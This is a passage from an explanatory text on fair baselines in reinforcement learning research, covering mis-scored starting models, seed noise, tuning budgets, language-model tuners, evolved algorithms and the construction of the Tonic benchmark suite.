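| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

On mathematics, SFT-then-RL beats the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 points on Llama. The Llama result makes sense because GRPO learns from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training questions at the start of reinforcement learning, so most groups probably contained both. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30%. However, the three published Llama scores come from runs with a simpler prompt, because the earlier teams had found that Llama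 could not follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues had no such trouble after correct SFT. Part of the 22-point gap could therefore be due to the prompt.

The comparison has other weaknesses. SRFT stayed 2.6 points ahead on the other subjects, and SFT alone did worse there than every mixed method. The researchers ran LUFFY and ReLIFT with only one seed each. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below its published mathematics result of 50.1, so it may itself be a weak baseline. Their main claim doesn't depend on these reruns, because 57.0 is also higher than every published mathematics average. They could not confirm that the SFT baselines for ReLIFT and HPT had the DeepSpeed bug, because neither team had released all its settings.

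The full SFT-then-RL run would also take more computation than LUFFY, roughly 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations by the team's own count, or about twice LUFFY's 6.7 × 10¹⁹. But a shorter version, with 50 reinforcement learning steps instead of 500 and a higher learning rate, took only 3.6 × 10¹⁹ and still averaged 55.6 on mathematics. Extra computation therefore can't explain the advantage over LUFFY or ReLIFT.

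The results invalidate the published comparisons but don't show that mixing the two kinds of training is useless. None of these papers had tried a mixed method on a model that had already gone through correct SFT. Mixing may also have benefits that mathematics scores don't measure. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), training with SFT and reinforcement learning in parallel preserved a model's general abilities, while every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points on them. But the model trained in parallel was less likely to solve a mathematics problem on the first attempt.

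### Baselines with poor settings

SRFT's SFT baseline was weak for a different reason. It used a learning rate ten times lower than the one for LUFFY and ReLIFT, and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 with these settings and 53.8 with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings, which were already public. SRFT scored 55.9 on the same tests, so its lead over SFT alone fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. The original SRFT paper had reported 49.7 for the baseline, which made the published lead 6.2 points.

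Poor tuning can also make GRPO look worse than it is. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares it with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a larger model grades the tokens that a smaller one writes. Across the learning rates tested, the best score reached during training, on tasks outside the training domain, ranged from 8.6 to 18.9 for GRPO and from 14.1 to 18.4 for OPD. A team that used GRPO's worst learning rate would have found OPD ahead by at least 5.5 points. With the best rate for each, GRPO led by 0.5 points and needed about half as much computation. That lead is too small to count for much, but OPD's apparent advantage would clearly have been a result of poor tuning.

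Other recent comparisons suggest that plain SFT is often underrated. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) examines methods that use reinforcement learning to make a model reason about the next portion of a text. Ordinary SFT on the same kind of data, followed by the same final stage of reinforcement learning, averaged 67.4 on six mathematics tests, against 64.2 and 63.6 for the two newer methods. Those methods also took over 60 times as many GPU-hours to train on the data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) challenges the popular belief quoted in its title. SFT could do better on unfamiliar problems when it had a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning received. Neither result means that SFT always wins, but both show that tuning an SFT baseline should include improving the quality and amount of its data.

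### Starting models with scores that were too low

The simplest baseline, the starting model, needs no training but can still be measured wrongly, because its score depends on the prompt, the limit on answer length, the sampling method and the program that extracts the final answer. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in their essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the official score or one from a standardised test. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly tested starting model.

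One of the seven papers reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. This was very surprising because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. But the paper reported a score of about 49% for the model before training, while the same model scored 64.3% in a standardised evaluation. If the paper's score for the trained model was right, random rewards raised it only about 6 points above the standardised score.

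In the online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that it had rescored only the starting model. A better test program might add about 15 points to both the starting and trained models, leaving the gain intact. The authors agreed that testing every model in one setup would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They added that two other papers also gave the starting model about 64%. Their main point was that if better test settings alone can raise the score, it is unclear whether the training improved the model's reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker charge than that the claims are false. This seems right, because the comparison shows only that the size of the gain is unknown.

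### Testing both models in the same way

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did score the baselines and the trained models under the same conditions, for a different set of models. The table shows three models that other teams trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. AIME is a demanding mathematics competition with 30 questions a year.

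| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |

The gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 remain when the models are tested under the same conditions, but they nearly disappear on AIME 2025, which took place after the starting model's release. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests. A modest improvement could also go undetected on AIME 2025 because it has so few questions and the scores are so low.

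Reinforcement learning added less to a small model that had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over this starting model. In the new tests, the starting model scored 28.7 on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9 and 31.3, which is not a significant difference. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0, improved reliably across several tests. The researchers also found that SFT produced more dependable gains than reinforcement learning, but the comparison is uneven because the SFT models were trained on solutions from larger, stronger models.

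Another way to treat both sides equally is to rescore the same outputs, as *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did with saved answers from models before and after training. Many scoring programs look first for an answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup. Before training, the models often wrote something like "The correct answer is B" in ordinary text, which the programs missed. Training taught the models to use the box.

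Lyu compared these programs with one that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain for four pairs of models fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. On one set of 500 science questions, the measured change for the same outputs ranged from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on the program.

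This supports Chandak and colleagues' general point, but not for every test. On MATH-500, both models in Lyu's pairs boxed nearly all the answers the program could read, so programs that read the box showed almost no false gain. In a pair of larger models, with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for only about 2% of the reported gain. Lyu generated new outputs with different prompts, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published score.

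A low starting score can also result from the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported another result that Chandak and colleagues examined. Training on a single problem raised the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0 to 73.6 on MATH-500, as much as training on 1,209 problems. Their appendix includes two revealing controls:

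| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| The same problem as a worked example in the prompt | 59.0 |
| 1,209 training problems, reward only for an answer in readable form | 65.0 |
| 1,209 training problems, reward for a correct answer | 73.6 |

More than three quarters of the gain was possible without rewarding correct answers. On the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the worked example alone raised the score from 51.0 to 75.4, compared with 79.2 after training on that problem. But four standard examples raised it only to 59.2, so a team would first have had to find an unusually good example. When a language model judged the small starting model's answers whether or not they were boxed, it found 35.8% correct, almost the same as the scoring program, so the program was not simply missing correct answers. The original prompt apparently led the model to write worse solutions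 as well as badly formatted ones.

The standard chat template, a fixed layout around the question, can also weaken the baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen models before reinforcement learning. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the level it reached without the template.

A fair comparison can use different prompts and settings for each model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best prompt format and sampling settings for each model separately, then keeping them fixed across tests. As with a tuned agent, the final score should come from fresh data, which here means questions that weren't used to choose the prompt or settings.

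### Noise from small tests

The same language model can score differently each time it is tested, because its words are usually chosen partly at random. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models on AIME 2024 with different seeds for these random choices, without retraining them, and scores varied by up to 15 percentage points across 20 runs.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 questions, its score in a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points, while one question is worth 3.3 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 2.6 points, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs for such small tests. As with agents, extra test runs can't replace extra training runs.

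Several other test conditions also changed the scores:

- Temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely words, moved them by up to 8 points.
- The same model scored up to 8 points differently on different computer clusters, even with several seeds.
- A low limit on answer length cut off long solutions before the model reached an answer.

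These effects are as large as many published gains, so copying a starting model's score from another paper is risky here too.

### When surprising results hold

Weak baselines don't explain every strange result. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues investigated when random rewards, a single training problem or only penalties for wrong answers are enough to improve a language model. They hypothesized that these shortcuts work if the starting model is already good at the task.

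They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct,

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* wrong answers) / (ways to choose *k* of all *n* answers)

A model that solves a problem in two of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.125 but a pass@8 of 1 − 3,003 / 12,870 = 0.77. It can already solve the problem but usually fails on a single attempt, so training may only need to make its correct answers more frequent.

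The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The model had a high pass@k on the Operation puzzles, which define new arithmetic symbols, and a low pass@k on SynLogic, a mixture of logic puzzles.

| Training | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| One selected problem | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 |

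Correct rewards worked best everywhere, and they were the only one of these options that worked well on SynLogic. Penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones gave 68.7 on MATH-500 but left SynLogic at 1.5. With random rewards, Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, fell from 32.5 to 26.8 on MATH-500 but rose from 60.4 to 69.2 on Operation.

The pattern fits the hypothesis, though not perfectly, since random rewards also added almost 9 points on SynLogic. The selected SynLogic puzzle was a poor test of training on one problem because the model initially never solved it, which left GRPO little to learn from. Models trained on easier puzzles improved on puzzles of the same type but not on other types.

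The starting score on MATH-500 may also be too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 for the same Qwen2.5-7B, almost 24 points more than Wu and colleagues did. Training with random rewards reached only 57.5, and training with correct rewards exceeded 64.6 by only about 6 points. The two teams used different test conditions, so the trained models might also have scored higher in Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup. The teams' starting scores agree almost exactly on AIME 2024 and another competition test, AMC 2023, and random rewards still raised the AMC score from 31.0 to 45.7. An under-scored baseline may therefore explain much of the effect on MATH-500, but probably not the effect as a whole.

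Some researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because neither model could complete any Operation puzzle and random rewards still helped there. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations for the gains from random rewards: a side effect of the clipping in GRPO, memorised test problems, and the strength of the starting model. It leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

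Adding a baseline trained with random rewards can help, though it does not settle that debate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends this baseline for any claim about reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In its experiments on Greek, the baseline scored the same as the starting model on every measure, so the training procedure alone could not have produced the gains from the real reward. On Qwen and MATH-500, the same baseline would have shown that much of the gain did not depend on correct rewards.

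## How to divide and report tuning effort

Several of the weak language-model baselines had learning rates that a short search would have corrected. To avoid this, researchers need to decide how to divide tuning effort before they start a comparison. They can run every algorithm at its published default settings, pick one configuration per algorithm and keep it for all tasks, or tune each algorithm equally on each task. These rules suit different purposes and can produce different winners.

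Here are three invented algorithms with three configurations each. Every cell gives the scores on two tasks.

| | Default settings | Second configuration | Third configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 65, 65 | 60, 70 | 70, 58 |
| Algorithm B | 40, 50 | 75, 75 | 78, 60 |
| Algorithm C | 50, 30 | 95, 20 | 25, 90 |

At the default settings, A wins with an average of 65. If each algorithm has to use one configuration for both tasks, B wins with 75 and C averages only 57.5. If the researchers pick the best configuration for each task separately, C wins with (95 + 90) / 2 = 92.5.

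Comparing algorithms at their default settings shows what a user gets from a program without tuning it. This saves the compute that tuning would need, but it favours algorithms whose developers chose the defaults on similar tasks. The favoured algorithm is usually the new method, because its developers have adjusted it on the tasks in their paper. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, add that code libraries usually don't document where their recommended settings came from, and that these settings typically transfer poorly to other environments.

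Using one configuration for all tasks shows how well an algorithm performs without retuning. This favours algorithms that tolerate a wide range of settings and penalises ones like C, whose good settings differ from task to task. Searching separately for each task shows how well an algorithm can perform when the user is able to tune it for that task. This favours algorithms that gain a lot from tuning, provided the search is long enough to find good settings. A company that will run one robot for years probably wants the results of separate searches, while someone who needs an agent for a hundred different simulations should care more about the single-configuration results.

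### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Luck can have a surprisingly large effect on which configuration wins a search, so researchers need to choose the configuration using tuning seeds and score it using different test seeds.

Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, and SAC on Pendulum, where a single arm must balance upright. They compared random search with two more elaborate methods. DEHB trains many configurations briefly and continues only with the best, while PB2 trains several agents side by side and can change their hyperparameters during training. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs. The table shows results from searches that evaluated configurations on a single seed. The numbers are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

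| Task and search method | Tuning seed | Test seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random search | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Acrobot, DEHB | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| Acrobot, PB2 | 305.3 | 353.7 |
| Pendulum, random search | 88.6 | 168.3 |
| Pendulum, DEHB | 111.5 | 150.5 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 77.8 | 840.7 |

On both tasks, the search method that scored best on the tuning seed scored lower than another method on the test seeds. A paper that reported tuning-seed scores for its own method and test-seed scores for the baselines could therefore show a large gain even if the two algorithms were identical.

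Evaluating each configuration on several seeds helped up to a point. With three tuning seeds, random search on Acrobot scored 88.2 in tuning and 98.8 in testing, a much smaller gap. With more than three, test performance generally got worse, and DEHB on Acrobot did best in testing with a single tuning seed. Eimer and colleagues think that averaging over more seeds makes the search itself harder. They still recommend at least five tuning seeds, which this experiment doesn't really support, though its results are noisy. Evaluating the chosen configuration on test seeds at least shows when the search has failed.

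### Automated search and grid search

Many researchers still tune by grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Trying three values for each of seven requires 3⁷ = 2,187 runs. Researchers therefore often tune only two or three hyperparameters, which is risky. When Eimer and colleagues varied hyperparameters one at a time, the worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually dominated on each task, but which ones differed between tasks.

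To test whether automated search could replace manual tuning, the researchers used it on IDAAC, an algorithm for the Procgen games that its developers had tuned with 810 runs. The automated searches got 16 or 64 runs. The researchers repeated each search three times and tested the chosen configurations on ten new seeds. On three Procgen games, the search method DEHB had an average rank of 1.7 with 16 runs, against 2.0 for the published settings (lower is better). With 64 runs, it was 1.0 against 1.3. Results were similar for PPO on three simulated robots, although it is unknown how much tuning the published PPO settings had received.

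This is good evidence that 64 automated runs can match 810 manual ones, but weaker evidence that they do better, because with only three games, a difference of 0.3 in average rank amounts to one place on one game. Random search, also an automated method, ranked behind the published settings at both budgets, and with 64 runs on the robot tasks it overfitted to the tuning seeds.

Eimer and colleagues also recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible. In support, they report that DEHB reached a score of about 71 on Acrobot (lower is better) whether it tuned only the learning rate or all 11 of PPO's hyperparameters. But these are tuning scores, and the configurations from the larger search appear to have averaged 341 on the test seeds. The advice is sensible given how many hyperparameters matter, but this result doesn't show that a larger search has no downside.

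### One configuration for every task

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the single-configuration rule into a procedure with four steps:

1. Run every configuration of every algorithm on every task, with only a few seeds, such as three.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale.
3. For each algorithm, choose the configuration with the highest average over all the tasks.
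4. Run that configuration again on every task with many more seeds, such as 100, and report those runs.

The common scale uses the pool of all scores that any algorithm and configuration achieved on a task:

converted score = (number of scores in the pool below this one) / (number of scores in the pool)

A run that beats 80 of 100 pooled scores gets 0.80. This conversion needs no human or expert reference score, but it makes the result depend on which algorithms are in the pool. Adding a very bad algorithm raises the converted scores of all the others, and a narrow win can count as much as a large one.

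The main advantage is statistical, because averaging over six tasks uses six times as many runs to choose a configuration as tuning for one task does. Patterson and colleagues measured the difference with four algorithms on six small tasks. They ran every configuration 250 times to establish the correct ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs and tuned separately for each task. The table shows how often those papers ranked the algorithms wrongly.

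| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With one configuration per algorithm, three tuning runs and 250 final runs, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. This took 1,762 processor-hours, compared with about 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs. The comparison makes the procedure look somewhat better than it is, because one overall ranking is easier to get right than six separate ones. Patterson and colleagues accept that three tuning runs are too few to draw conclusions about individual tasks.

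The rule also exposed a weakness in one of the two DQN-type agents. The agent looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each task. With a single configuration, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the configuration that worked best overall gave up performance on those two tasks.

A common shortcut is to tune on a few tasks and apply the result to the rest. When Patterson and colleagues simulated this by tuning on two of the six tasks, the ranking varied widely, even with 100 runs per configuration. Tuning on all six tasks gave a far more stable ranking with only three runs per configuration.

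The procedure is also practical on larger benchmarks. The team used it to test whether DDPG explores better with random noise that drifts smoothly over time or with independent noise at every step. They tried 36 configurations on 28 robot tasks with three runs each, then ran the best configuration 30 times per task. This took 3,024 + 840 = 3,864 runs for one version of DDPG, whereas running every configuration 30 times on every task would have taken 30,240. They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of noise.

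### Scores at several tuning budgets

Even when each algorithm has its own search, the comparison depends on the budget, as the expected-best curves described earlier show. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* gives an example from recorded data in which the algorithms CRR and BREMEN swap ranks once a team can test eight policies. Those curves count the policies tried and assume that each test measures a policy's true average, but a policy may score above its average in a single test episode by luck.

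Jackson and colleagues therefore count test episodes instead. They first define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that nobody can switch to a more convenient range on each dataset. The evaluation then works as follows:

1. Draw 20 configurations at random from the ranges and train one policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and save all the returns.
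3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a team that has to choose between them. For each test episode, the team selects a policy and sees one of its saved returns.
4. After every episode, note which policy the team would deploy and record that policy's true average return.
5. Repeat the last two steps 500 times and plot the average against the number of test episodes.

The simulated team selects policies with an upper confidence bound rule, which always tests the policy with the highest value of

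average return so far + *c* × √(ln(all episodes so far) / episodes of this policy)

The second term is large for policies with few tests, so the rule tests every policy before it concentrates on the best. The constant *c* sets how much it explores.

On nine datasets, no algorithm was best throughout. ReBRAC led at some budget on five of them and IQL on four. Performance sometimes fell as the number of test episodes grew, which Jackson and colleagues traced to policies with a mediocre average but occasional very high returns. Suppose four policies always score 80, while four others score 100 in 40% of episodes and 50 in the rest, an average of 70. A team that tests one policy at random and deploys it gets 75 on average. A team that tests each of the eight once and deploys the top scorer gets only about 71, because with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87 at least one policy scores 100, and the team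 then deploys a policy that averages 70.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues used this evaluation in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), which introduced a planning method for agents that learn from recorded data to reach distant goals. They tested 60 configurations on a maze where certain spots teleport a four-legged robot to one of several places at random.

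| Test episodes | Expected success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 12–88% |
| 5 | 71% | 30–88% |
| 35 | 80% | 62–88% |
| 200 | 84% | 67–88% |

The best tuned baseline reached 53%, and even an arbitrary configuration of the new method did better on average, so a longer search is unlikely to be the only reason for the advantage on this maze. However, the interval in the first row is very wide, and an unlucky team with one test episode could end up at 12%. The headline result for this maze was 90%, from the best configuration in the researchers' search. A team should expect a lower result than that, even after 200 test episodes.

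Bae and colleagues drew the curve only for their own method. They reported the baselines as single scores, some copied from official results and others obtained from reruns under each original paper's tuning procedure. Curves for the baselines would have shown whether any of them catches up at larger budgets.

Such a curve also omits the effort spent choosing the ranges and training the policies before testing them. If developers have already narrowed their method's ranges on the same tasks, its curve will start higher than that of a baseline with the wide ranges from its original paper.

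### Equal trials, unequal searches

Giving every algorithm 25 trials, the low end of the range that JumpStart's developers recommend, seems fair but may not be. Suppose that a third of each important hyperparameter's range works well, that a good configuration needs all of them in their good thirds, and that random search draws the values independently. With *d* important hyperparameters, one draw succeeds with probability (1/3)ᵈ, and

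chance of at least one good configuration in *n* draws = 1 − (1 − (1/3)ᵈ)ⁿ

| Important hyperparameters | Chance of success in 25 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 2 | 95% | 26 |
| 3 | 61% | 80 |
| 4 | 27% | 242 |

An algorithm with four important hyperparameters would need about 30 times as many draws as an algorithm with one. The gap is probably smaller in real searches, because Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters usually dominate. Some of the difference is a real property of the algorithm, since users have to do the extra tuning too.

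Trials can also differ in how much computation they take. In the experiment by Patterson and colleagues, the two neural-network algorithms had 48 configurations and took 20 minutes per run, while the two older algorithms had 72 and took two minutes. The older algorithms therefore got 50% more configurations but used only 15% as much computation. With equal computation, they could have tried 480. To account for this, researchers can equalise computation and also report the expected best score at equal numbers of trials.

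If full searches take too much compute, short training runs can weed out poor configurations. Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations in their experiments tended to learn quickly from the start, which supports this approach. But the Atari study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best settings for short runs often failed in long ones, so screening can eliminate a configuration that learns slowly at first but would have performed best after full training. Keeping a few middling configurations for full training reduces this risk and adds little compute.

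### Tuning by language-model agents

Language models may soon make it much easier to tune every baseline. In *AgentHPOBench* (July 2026), Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can tune experiments from 30 published machine-learning projects, three of them in reinforcement learning. Each test began with a run at a fixed starting configuration. The model then chose five new configurations in a row, and each run used about 10% of the original training budget. Only the last run counted:

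score = (last result − starting result) / (published result − starting result), limited to between −1 and 1

| Tuner | All 30 tasks | 3 reinforcement learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.821 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.260 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.124 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.192 |

BOHB, like DEHB, tests many configurations with short runs, and JumpStart used TPE alongside random search. The language models were clearly better, but the rules of the test favoured them. They could read the task description, the training logs and secondary measurements, while the conventional methods received only earlier configurations and their scores. The test also counted only the last of five runs, which especially disadvantages random search because its fifth configuration is just another random draw. A researcher would normally keep the best of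 the five. Five trials are also very few for TPE, which has to learn from earlier results.

The experiment shows that language models can find useful settings in a few runs, but not that they beat a well-run conventional search with 50 trials. Stronger models have appeared since. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to improve on the starting configuration in 7 of the 30 tasks.

Using the same language model and number of trials to tune every algorithm wouldn't guarantee that the tuning is equal. The model's training data probably includes hundreds of discussions of PPO's settings and none of a method invented last month. This would favour the baseline, which is the safer direction for an error. But if the new method's developers also write the model's instructions, they may include what they know about their own algorithm. Researchers should therefore publish the instructions and name the model,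 as they would name a search program.

### Evolved algorithms and baselines without a search

Language models can rewrite the algorithm as well as its settings. In *RLDISCOVER*, from October 2026, a model edits five parts of a working program, including the critic's loss and the handling of observations. Each search produced 240 candidate programs. About 230 passed a duplicate check and got a short training run, around 18 got a longer one, and the best five were trained in full with three seeds. This took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,330 for training every candidate in full.

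The evolved programs scored higher than their starting programs in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But the starting programs kept fixed hyperparameters, so the comparison is between the winner of a search through 230 programs and a baseline that received no search. The reported gains therefore combine the true gain with the baseline's shortfall from lack of tuning.

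The half-cheetah results suggest how large the shortfall can be. The researchers started one search from their own SAC program and another from CleanRL's, using the same network size and hyperparameters for both.

| Starting program | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own SAC | 5,094 | 9,054 |
| CleanRL's SAC | 11,002 | 11,065 |

The first search, which started from the team's own program, raised the return by 78%, but the evolved program scored well below CleanRL's unmodified one. When the search started from CleanRL's program, the gain was 0.6%. Over nine tasks, the average gain was 35.0% with the team's own program and 9.2% with the stronger open-source ones. The median gain with the open-source programs was only 2.6%. All nine of these gains were positive, but six were smaller than the combined standard deviation of the runs before and after the search.

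Some of the evolved changes also resemble ordinary tuning. The winning program on one cheetah task multiplies the reward by five, and the one for a four-legged robot multiplies it by ten. Reward scale is a hyperparameter that can be tuned in plain SAC. Other changes, such as new formulas for combining SAC's two critics, go beyond tuning. Without a tuned baseline, it is hard to tell how much each kind of change contributed.

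The same 87 GPU-hours would have been enough for a fair control, a search over configurations of SAC. A full evaluation with three seeds takes about 5.8 GPU-hours, so the researchers could have fully trained 15 configurations, or screened about 230 with the staged procedure. If the evolved programs beat the winner of that search on new seeds, the gain would be much more convincing. The researchers did rerun the winning programs, but with the same three seeds they had used to select them.

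The results show that a language model can repair a weak program automatically, which is useful. The best evidence of a more general improvement comes from running the evolved programs on tasks that the search had not used to select them. Three of four evolved programs beat the team's SAC baseline on six or seven of eight such tasks. This makes pure overfitting to one task unlikely, but the baseline was again untuned.

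### A worked reporting template

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how much tuning each method received. Eimer and colleagues provide a checklist for reporting this. The example below follows its main points and adds rows for the comparison's purpose, earlier tuning and the scoring of results. It describes an invented comparison of SAC with a new method on four robot tasks. Each run takes two GPU-hours for SAC and three for the new method.

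| Item | SAC | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the better algorithm for a user with 1,080 GPU-hours for tuning | Same |
| Search space | Learning rate 0.00003–0.003 and reward scale 0.1–10 (both logarithmic), discount factor 0.95–0.999 | The same three, plus a penalty weight of 0.01–10 (logarithmic) |
| Search method | Random search, separately for each task | Same |
| Budget | 45 configurations × 3 seeds × 4 tasks × 2 hours = 1,080 GPU-hours | 30 configurations × 3 seeds × 4 tasks × 3 hours = 1,080 GPU-hours |
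| Earlier tuning | None by this team | About 200 runs on the hopper, which is not one of the four tasks |
| Selection rule | Highest average return of the final policy over the tuning seeds | Same |
| Tuning seeds | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Test seeds | 100–119 | 100–119 |
| Reported score | Average return of the final policy over 100 episodes, with a 95% interval over the 20 test runs | Same |
| Additional results | Chosen configurations, all search scores, expected best score after 10, 20 and 30 trials | Same |

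The row on earlier tuning is the easiest to forget, and it is often where the two algorithms differ most. If the budget is set in GPU-hours, both algorithms also need to run on comparable hardware.

If a team takes a baseline's settings from an earlier paper, the same rows should describe the search that produced them. When that information is missing, Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning the baseline again. A team that can't do so can write "published settings, search unknown" in the budget row, so readers at least know that the baseline may be performing far below its best.

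## How suites of standard agents are built and used

Few teams can retrain every standard agent each time they test a new idea. A benchmark suite is a fixed set of agents and tasks with shared code, settings and published results, so one group can train the agents and everyone else can compare new methods with them. Tonic, the continuous-control library mentioned earlier as a source of lower bounds, is a good first example because its construction is simple and well documented.

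### Building Tonic

Pardo included eight agents, five of which are familiar by now (TRPO, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC). Of the other three, A2C is a simple on-policy agent that learns slowly because it uses each batch of experience for only one policy update. D4PG extends DDPG with a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of just the average. MPO is more complicated, and Pardo considered it very powerful if carefully tuned.

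The agents share code wherever their algorithms allow it. Networks, replay memories, exploration noise and update rules are separate modules, so DDPG and TD3 can use the same replay memory and differ only in how they learn from it. This removes many of the accidental differences between agents from different libraries, but a bug in a shared module affects every agent that uses it.

All eight agents also go through the same training loop:

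1. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, which it always expresses as numbers between −1 and 1.
2. The environment returns the reward, the next observation and two separate signals. One marks a true ending, such as a fall, and the other marks any restart, including a restart at the time limit.
3. The agent records the step and updates its networks whenever its algorithm calls for it.
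4. At regular intervals, the program plays five test episodes in a separate copy of the environment and logs the average return.
5. The program periodically saves the networks, so that other people can run the trained agent.

Testing uses the separate copy, so it doesn't interrupt a training episode. The fixed test schedule prevents anyone from scoring one agent on its training episodes and another on its best test. The two signals in step 2 keep agents from treating a time limit as a fall, a mistake Pardo and colleagues had analysed three years earlier.

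The tasks came from three collections: 17 from OpenAI Gym, 10 from PyBullet and 43 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Seven agents trained on all 70. D4PG trained only on the 43 Control Suite tasks, because its critic needs to know the range of possible rewards in advance. With seeds 0 to 9 for every agent, this gives

7 agents × 70 tasks × 10 seeds = 4,900 runs

1 agent × 43 tasks × 10 seeds = 430 runs

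total = 5,330 runs

The benchmark took about 27 billion steps, at 5 million per run. Because of the missing tasks, D4PG's average can be compared with the other agents' averages only on the Control Suite.

Pardo specified only the task, the agent and the seed for each run, and left everything else at the default settings. The agents therefore ran under identical conditions, and none was tuned for individual tasks. Tuning would have required many more runs. The 5,330 runs cover 533 pairings of agent and task, so trying 25 configurations for each pairing would have added 13,325 runs, even with a single seed.

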